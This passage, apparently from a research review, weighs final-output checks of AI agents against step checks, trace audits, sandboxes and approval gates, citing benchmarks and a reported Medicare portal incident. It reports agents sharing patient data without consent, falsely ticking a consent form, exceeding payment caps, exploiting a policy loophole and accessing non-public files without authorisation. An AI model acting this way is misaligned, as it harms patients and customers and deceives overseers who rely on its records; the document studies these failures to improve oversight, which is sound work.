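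To reduce the bias, Andrade and colleagues split the check into two steps, a method they call *self-grounded verification*. The verifier first describes how people usually accomplish such a task, seeing only the instruction and the opening screen. It then judges the run against that description. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the method cut the share of failed runs that passed from 45% to 24%, but the share of successful runs rejected rose from 6% to 12%. With GPT-5, the share of failed runs that passed fell from 22% to 13%.

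Andrade and colleagues then had agents work under supervision. In one setting, the verifier stepped in only when the agent tried to stop, and if it found a fault, the agent could continue. In the other, it also checked the work every five steps. These are the success rates:

| When the verifier checks | OSWorld, ordinary | OSWorld, self-grounded | VisualWebArena, ordinary | VisualWebArena, self-grounded |
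|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21.7% | 21.7% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| When the agent tries to stop | 23.4% | 24.9% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Every five steps | 24.3% | 26.5% | 46.9% | 54.9% |

Checking every five steps did slightly better than checking only at the end in all four comparisons. With the self-grounded verifier, the difference was about six of the 369 OSWorld tasks and eight of the 910 web tasks in VisualWebArena. On VisualWebArena, improving the judge added 7.9 points to the result of the final check, while checking more often added less than one point.

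On OSWorld, timing and judgment mattered about equally. Andrade and colleagues suggest that desktop actions can be more destructive, such as deleting a file, so an early warning can prevent damage that later advice can't repair. However, results varied by program. Frequent checks raised success from 36% to 47% in the email program Thunderbird but lowered it from 62% to 57% in the code editor VS Code.

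These models are now old, and newer ones can err in the opposite direction. When Rosset and colleagues gave an existing web verifier a newer model, the verifier mostly became stricter. On their in-house set, it passed 10% of failed runs, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of successful runs, up from 24%.

### Checking a report claim by claim

A report or workbook may contain hundreds of figures, and a model cannot easily tell which are wrong just by reading it through. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) break the output into separate claims and check them against the source files. They first have an agent do the same task ten times so that the verifier can compare the results.

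Suppose a task asks for a company's revenue in the 2025 financial year. Two runs give 100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, from the final one. All three give the figure in dollars. VeriHarness deals with this in three stages, using the same model that did the work:

- One instance of the model looks for claims on which the runs differ and for evidence that would settle them. It finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right.
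- Another instance looks for errors in what the runs agree on, and for requirements that all of them missed. It finds that the company reports in euros.
- A fresh instance reads both sets of findings, chooses the best run to build on and plans the corrections. The revised report gives 120 million euros and comes with a record of the evidence.

A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars. Zhang, Han and colleagues measured how misleading votes can be on professional tasks in banking, law and consulting by running Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each task. When all ten runs gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the runs differed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

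An agent that misreads a document once is likely to misread it again. If all ten attempts contain the same error, choosing among them can't remove it, however good the check is. The agent or someone else has to correct the report.

Across five benchmarks of office work, VeriHarness scored on average 6.2 points higher than a single run when Gemini 3.5 Flash did both the work and the checking, and 6.4 points higher when Claude Opus 4.8 did both. Choosing a run without revising it gained 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude. A verifier with the same files and tools but without VeriHarness's procedure achieved about half the gain from choosing, so access to evidence helps, but much depends on how the verifier uses it.

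The study's roughly 26,000 runs cost more than $100,000, or about $4 each. At that rate, ten runs cost about $40 before the operator pays for the verifier. That may be acceptable for a report to investors but not for a routine summary. The method also relies on premise 5. An agent can draft a report ten times without harm, but it can't issue ten refunds and let a verifier choose the best one.

### Separating the grader from the worker

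Anthropic's outcome grader works in a separate context from the agent whose work it judges. Good evidence supports this kind of separation. In early versions of Rosset and colleagues' verifier, a single model call wrote the scoring criteria and applied them. It tended to write criteria that were lenient or that matched what the agent had done instead of what the user had asked for. The model now writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. A developer who writes the rubric in advance avoids the same problem. VeriHarness uses a fresh context for its final decision for a similar reason.

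A fresh context doesn't give the grader new knowledge or better judgment. Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when the agent and the verifier came from different model families, so using another company's model as the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. Taking a majority of several verdicts didn't help either, because a single verdict from their ordinary verifier was right only 48% of the time on failed VisualWebArena runs.

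Sending work back gives an agent more chances to get a wrong result accepted. Suppose a grader accepts 37% of wrong results, as the retail verifier did among runs that claimed completion. If an agent submits three wrong results, the chance that the grader accepts one of them is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, assuming its verdicts are independent. A grader with a good rubric and access to the finished work should do much better than the retail verifier, but Anthropic's grader can allow up to 20 attempts.

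### When the check is neither cheap nor reliable

A model-judged check tends to be cheap when it reads little, as the retail verifier did, and more reliable when it gathers evidence for itself, as VeriCUA does. The two are easiest to combine when a few accessible facts settle the question. To confirm a $200 refund, a grader needs only the payment record and the customer's request, and a simple program can do the part that involves looking up the amount. (Neither would show whether the agent broke a rule on the way to the right refund.)

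Suppose the airline asks its agent for a report on why refund costs rose last year. The grader has to find the records behind each figure, repeat the calculations and decide whether the explanation is fair. This may take as much work as writing the report, so the asymmetry of verification that premise 1 relies on largely disappears. If the records are incomplete, the grader must either abstain, which leaves the work to a person, or approve claims it hasn't confirmed. Comparing reports from ten runs of the agent would expose some errors, but not those that appear in every report.

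A final check by a model is therefore neither cheap nor reliable when the grader has to redo much of the work, can't reach the evidence it needs, or judges an agent that usually fails. When the agent usually fails, many of the results the grader accepts are wrong even if its false-pass rate is low, as on ScienceBoard. Most of the cost also goes on work the operator can't use.

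## Correct end states reached by rule-breaking or irreversible actions

The airline's agent can refund the right $200 without checking who asked for it. The database will look exactly as it should, so premise 4, that everything that matters shows in the end state, fails. If the agent instead sends the $200 to a stranger, a final check will catch the mistake only after the money has gone. In that case premise 5 fails, because the operator can't throw the failed run away and repeat it without harm.

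### Patients' cases completed without permission

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures how often agents reach the right outcome by breaking a rule. It simulates 47 real cases of patient advocacy, which means helping someone get care that a clinician has recommended, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and placing the order. The agent contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers, each of which has only part of the information. Expert advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions for each case.

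A run passes the strict grade only if the agent meets four conditions:

- It reaches every required outcome.
- It has the necessary permission for each protected action, such as the patient's consent before it sends medical records.
- It uses only facts that it has confirmed with a source.
- It does nothing that the case prohibits.

A program decides all four from the state of the simulation and a log of the agent's actions. A language model first translates the agent's messages into actions the program recognises, and Vasudevan and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the translations were in these runs.

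Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 667. An accurate check of the outcomes would therefore have passed 254 runs (28% of the 921) that broke at least one rule. In 164 of these, the agent lacked a necessary permission. In 126 it relied on something it hadn't confirmed, and in 88 it did something the case prohibited. (Some runs had more than one fault.)

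| Model | Reached every outcome | Also kept to the rules | Share of completed runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 52.5% | 44.0% | 16% |

Claude Opus 5 completed far more cases than any other model but only tied with Grok 4.6 on the strict grade. With 47 cases, the benchmark can't separate the top six models on that grade. The share of completed runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on light cases to 24% on standard cases and 45% on hard ones. Part of this rise comes from how difficulty is scored. The score counts the permissions an agent lacks at the start, and more missing permissions mean more chances to break a rule.

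Agents didn't seem to be taking shortcuts. Completed runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those without. When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation was shorter only a third of the time.

An operator who reduces an agent's reasoning to save money and checks only outcomes can also see a modest drop in quality and miss a sharp rise in rule-breaking. When Vasudevan and colleagues set Muse Spark 1.2 to do as little reasoning as possible, the share of runs that reached every outcome fell from 52.5% to 44.0%, while the share that did so without breaking a rule fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. Among runs that reached every outcome, the share that broke a rule therefore rose from 16% to 61%.

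All 47 cases come from one advocacy platform, and without a human baseline, nobody knows how often experienced advocates would break the same rules.

### A consent that didn't cover the clinic

In one case, a patient wants a mobility scooter through Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One run by Claude Opus 5 went as follows:

1. At step 26, the agent asked the patient for permission to contact his primary care office and to sign a consent form for that office. He agreed.
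2. At step 34, it filled in the form and ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the consent ends and how to revoke it. The agent had never asked him about either.
3. At step 65, it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number. It said he had signed a consent for this evaluation, but his consent covered only the primary care office.

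At the end of the run, the appointment is booked and a completed consent form is on file. A grader might even count the form in the agent's favour, because nothing on it shows that the box was ticked falsely.

The unauthorised booking would be easier to catch. If the system stored the name of the organisation that each consent covers, a program could compare those names with the organisations that received the patient's details and find no consent for the wheelchair clinic. The violations visible in the end state therefore depend partly on what the operator records. But a record that the agent fills in itself proves little, and only the conversation shows that the agent never discussed revocation with the patient.

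Trying again wouldn't have helped either. All 16 runs that reached every outcome in this case made the same kind of false entry on the consent form, although a safe route existed. Across the benchmark, when a model lacked a permission in at least one of its three attempts at a case, it lacked one in at least two of them 68% of the time.

### How serious are the violations?

Two studies of simulated customer service found violations in an even larger share of successful runs, although the models they tested are now old. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) regraded runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on Yao and colleagues' retail and airline tasks. A success counted only if a model judge found that the agent had followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes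 and answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one of these requirements. In retail, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and upheld its verdict in about 94% to 95% of them.

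*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) tested AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a model to check finished traces for violations. The traces came from τ²-bench, a successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

A defender of final checks can reply that many of these violations don't matter, and the details partly support this. AgentPex found 723 violations in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traces, and 449 of them broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one perfect-scoring run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel the duplicates, and it cancelled the right two without harming the customer. AgentPex still flagged four opinionated or overly polite remarks, four messages that accompanied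 tool calls, and the agent's failure to recheck the bookings after cancelling. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents do something an operator should worry about.

Other violations are more serious. In the same study, o4-mini made account changes seven times without verifying the customer's identity, the same fault as in the refund paid without an identity check. A simple count of violations gives this fault the same weight as a polite remark, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their grade also weights all violations equally.

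Some of the violations that Cao and colleagues found also don't count against premise 4. In the airline runs, between 35% and 65% of violations, depending on the model, were false statements about policy or data. What an agent tells a customer is part of its output, so a grader can check it afterwards. The benchmark passed these runs because it tests only whether the messages contain the required information, not whether the rest is true. This is a weakness in the check (premise 1) that a better final check could fix. Actions that broke company policy, which are stronger evidence against premise 4, made up 24% to 35% of violations.

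The violations in BABA-Bench are harder to dismiss. Of the 1,365 incidents in which an agent lacked a permission, 82% concerned the patient's consent. The largest group (584) involved exchanging the patient's information without consent.

Checks can also be too strict. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer, though the airline might not agree. τ²-bench grades the final database and the agent's messages, so a final check rejected the run, not an audit of the agent's steps. A trace audit might well have passed it, because an agent that uses a loophole keeps to the letter of the rules.

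### Reading the trace afterwards

A stronger reply is that an operator can find most of these violations by reading the trace after the run, without checking any steps along the way. AgentPex and the judge from Cao and colleagues both worked this way. An AgentPex audit took 139 seconds and cost about 2 cents per run. BABA-Bench's program checks each action as it happens, but the grade comes from the log and the state of the simulation, so an auditor with the same records could reach the same verdict afterwards. These studies are strong evidence against checking only the output, but not against waiting until the run ends to check.

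How many failures a trace audit finds depends on the model doing the audit. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated companies in which several agents divide the work, and tested an auditor on 100 finished traces, 44 of which contained a known failure. The auditor found all 44 when it used GPT-5.6 Sol and 18 when it used Grok 4.20 with the same procedure.

Ma and colleagues also required the auditor to cite the steps behind each finding. GPT-5.6 Sol's citations led to the corresponding steps for 80 of 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 with only a simple prompt. Citations let a person check a finding without rereading the whole trace, though a cited finding can still be wrong.

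The same auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces without the known failure. It was free to report anything, so some of these problems may have been real, but somebody has to read the reports to decide which. Sharma and colleagues warn that a tool that flags every stylistic lapse alongside serious breaches will cause alert fatigue, in which developers stop paying attention.

A trace audit can't replace a check of the end state either. AgentPex's test of whether agents followed the rules for their replies flagged only 48% of the runs that τ²-bench had marked as failed. Sharma and colleagues note that wrong database entries often don't show up in the conversation. An operator who cares about the result and how the agent reached it has to check both the end state and the trace.

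### Faults that later agents catch

When several agents work in sequence, a later agent may correct an earlier one's fault before it reaches a customer. This extends premise 2 (self-recovery) from one agent to a group. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, such corrections happened often in one workflow and almost never in another.

The first workflow handles a request for a discount. In one run, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager personally favoured an 18% discount, which the pricing committee hadn't approved. One agent's summary left out the lack of approval, another agent recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the company had approved the discount. Incorrect information appeared during a handoff in 96 of 150 runs, and the workflow caught it before it reached the customer in 60 of those 96.

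In the other workflow, one agent passes an employee's request to a specialist agent with access to restricted records, including information the employee isn't allowed to see. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 cases, and the first agent passed it on to the employee in 70 of them. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs. The first agent has no reason to hold back an answer that looks complete and helpful unless it knows the employee's permissions.

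Ma and colleagues also studied a violation that is easier to see at the end of a run than along the way. Several service agents could pay compensation to the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and the company capped the total. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the cap. A step check that compared each payment with the agent's own limit could have found nothing wrong. The excess is easy to see in the ledger, but by then the customer has the money.

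### Deleted files, sent money and read data

Neither a final check nor a trace audit can bring back a file once the agent has deleted the only copy. The operator learns what happened and can try to limit the damage, for example by asking a bank to recall a payment or by warning the people whose data the agent saw.

An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, and the recipient of a mistaken payment may return it, but an operator can't undo the reading of confidential data. Reading also leaves the data unchanged. Cao and colleagues' framework separates reading from writing partly because only writing changes the environment. An unauthorised read can therefore violate both premises 4 and 5, because the end state may show no sign of it and a new run can't reverse it.

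Retries make this kind of harm more likely, because every rejected booking sends the agent back to take the same risk. At the worked calculation's original settings, the airline needed 1.36 attempts for each accepted booking. If 1% of attempts expose another customer's data, that means 1.36 exposures for every 100 accepted bookings. A stricter grader that raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase this to 1.6 attempts per accepted booking and 1.6 exposures per 100.

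An incident in Australia shows how late an agent's rule-breaking can be discovered. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent had no authorisation and investigators didn't believe it had accessed personal information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

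Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Albanese said this had taken "way too long".

A final check of the agent's research could have confirmed every figure on medical spending without revealing what else the agent had accessed. OpenAI's review, in effect a trace audit, found the incident. Even an audit minutes after the run would have come too late to prevent the agent from reading the files, but it could have allowed the agency to begin its own investigation in June instead of September.

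Auditing old traces in bulk is also expensive. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its continuing review of 50 petabytes of data. Even at AgentPex's price of about 2 cents per run, a company that trains agents on this scale would pay around $19 million to audit a billion runs, though the audits could still be worth the money.

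### Sandboxes and drafts

Checking the final output can't undo an action the agent has already taken, so an operator has to limit what the agent can do before the check. One way is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment like those in most benchmarks, where its actions affect only copies that the operator can discard.

The sandbox has to actually be isolated, though. OpenAI says that a misconfigured testing environment let its models reach the public internet during evaluations by outside testers. Many tasks also require outside access, such as booking an appointment at a real clinic or looking up current statistics on the site that publishes them. Read-only access stops an agent from changing the statistics, but the operator also has to restrict which data the agent can reach to keep it from reading something it shouldn't.

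Another way is to have the agent prepare a *draft*, which has no effect until somebody submits it. The form tool in BABA-Bench separates filling in and reviewing a form from submitting it. Drafts suit final checks well because a grader can inspect the proposed action before anything irreversible happens. The airline's agent could prepare a refund, a change of flight and a message to the traveller, then stop. One check would cover all three, and a rejected draft would waste only the computation.

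In the scooter case, a draft of the booking would show the wheelchair clinic's name and the personal details the agent planned to send. A grader with access to the patient's recorded consent could see that it didn't cover this clinic.

Drafts work less well when later steps depend on the effects of earlier ones. If the supplier needs the results of the clinic's evaluation, the agent can't finish drafting the scooter order until the evaluation has taken place. It has to make a real booking for the evaluation partway through the run, so checking that booking can't wait until the end.

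### Approval before irreversible actions

An *approval gate* blocks certain agent actions until a program, a model or a person approves them. The operator first has to decide which actions need approval. Vasudevan and colleagues give submitting an appeal and releasing records to the wrong party as examples of actions that an agent can't reverse. Messages may need a gate too, since even a question to a clinic can disclose a patient's date of birth.

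Telling the agent the rules isn't an adequate substitute. In BABA-Bench, agents opened a guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs. Averaged over nine models, permission failures occurred in 29% of the runs in which the agent had read the guide and 39% of the runs in which it hadn't. The guide may not have caused this difference, but the 29% failure rate shows that agents often break a rule they have just read.

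A gate also needs enough context to judge an action. In the compensation workflow, it would need the total already paid to the customer and the size of the new payment. For the restricted records, Ma and colleagues changed the workflow so that each request included the employee's permissions. In 20 new runs, the agents answered every time without disclosing anything they shouldn't have. In another workflow, the researchers added a check of the evidence before an agent could enter the cause of an incident in the official record. Across the five workflows they repaired, the targeted failure occurred in 3 of 100 new runs. They tested each repair with one fixed set-up, whereas the original experiments covered ten models, so the repairs might work less well with other agents.

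Gates cause fewer false alarms than checks on every step because there are fewer of them. In the earlier example of a flawless 40-step run, gates on eight steps would cut the chance of an interruption from 55% to 15% (1 − 0.98^8). A false alarm at a gate also only delays the run if the approver looks again and lets the action through. But people who have to approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them, as developers do when an audit tool raises too many alerts.

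### Can the argument accept an approval gate?

An approval gate is a step check under the definition used for agents, because it can stop a single action during the run. A defender of final checks might object that it is a form of access control, because it doesn't assess whether the agent is working well or likely to succeed. Similarly, many companies require a manager's signature for large refunds without supervising everything else their staff do.

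This distinction is reasonable, and it explains why premise 3 is a weak objection to gates. Most of the overhead and disruption measured in earlier experiments came from judging an agent's progress repeatedly. A gate checks something narrower, and only at a few points. A fixed limit on access, such as the airline giving its agent no access to the payroll system, doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's steps.

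So a defender who accepts approval gates can still leave most of the run unchecked until the end, but can no longer claim that the operator needs to check only the final output. The final check depends on the gates to keep premise 5 true.

It gives less support to premise 4. A gate that required a valid consent for each organisation would have stopped the booking at the wheelchair clinic, but it wouldn't have caught the false tick on the consent form unless it also compared the form with the conversation. A gate works only for actions the operator recognised as risky in advance, and looking up statistics on medical spending doesn't seem to need one.
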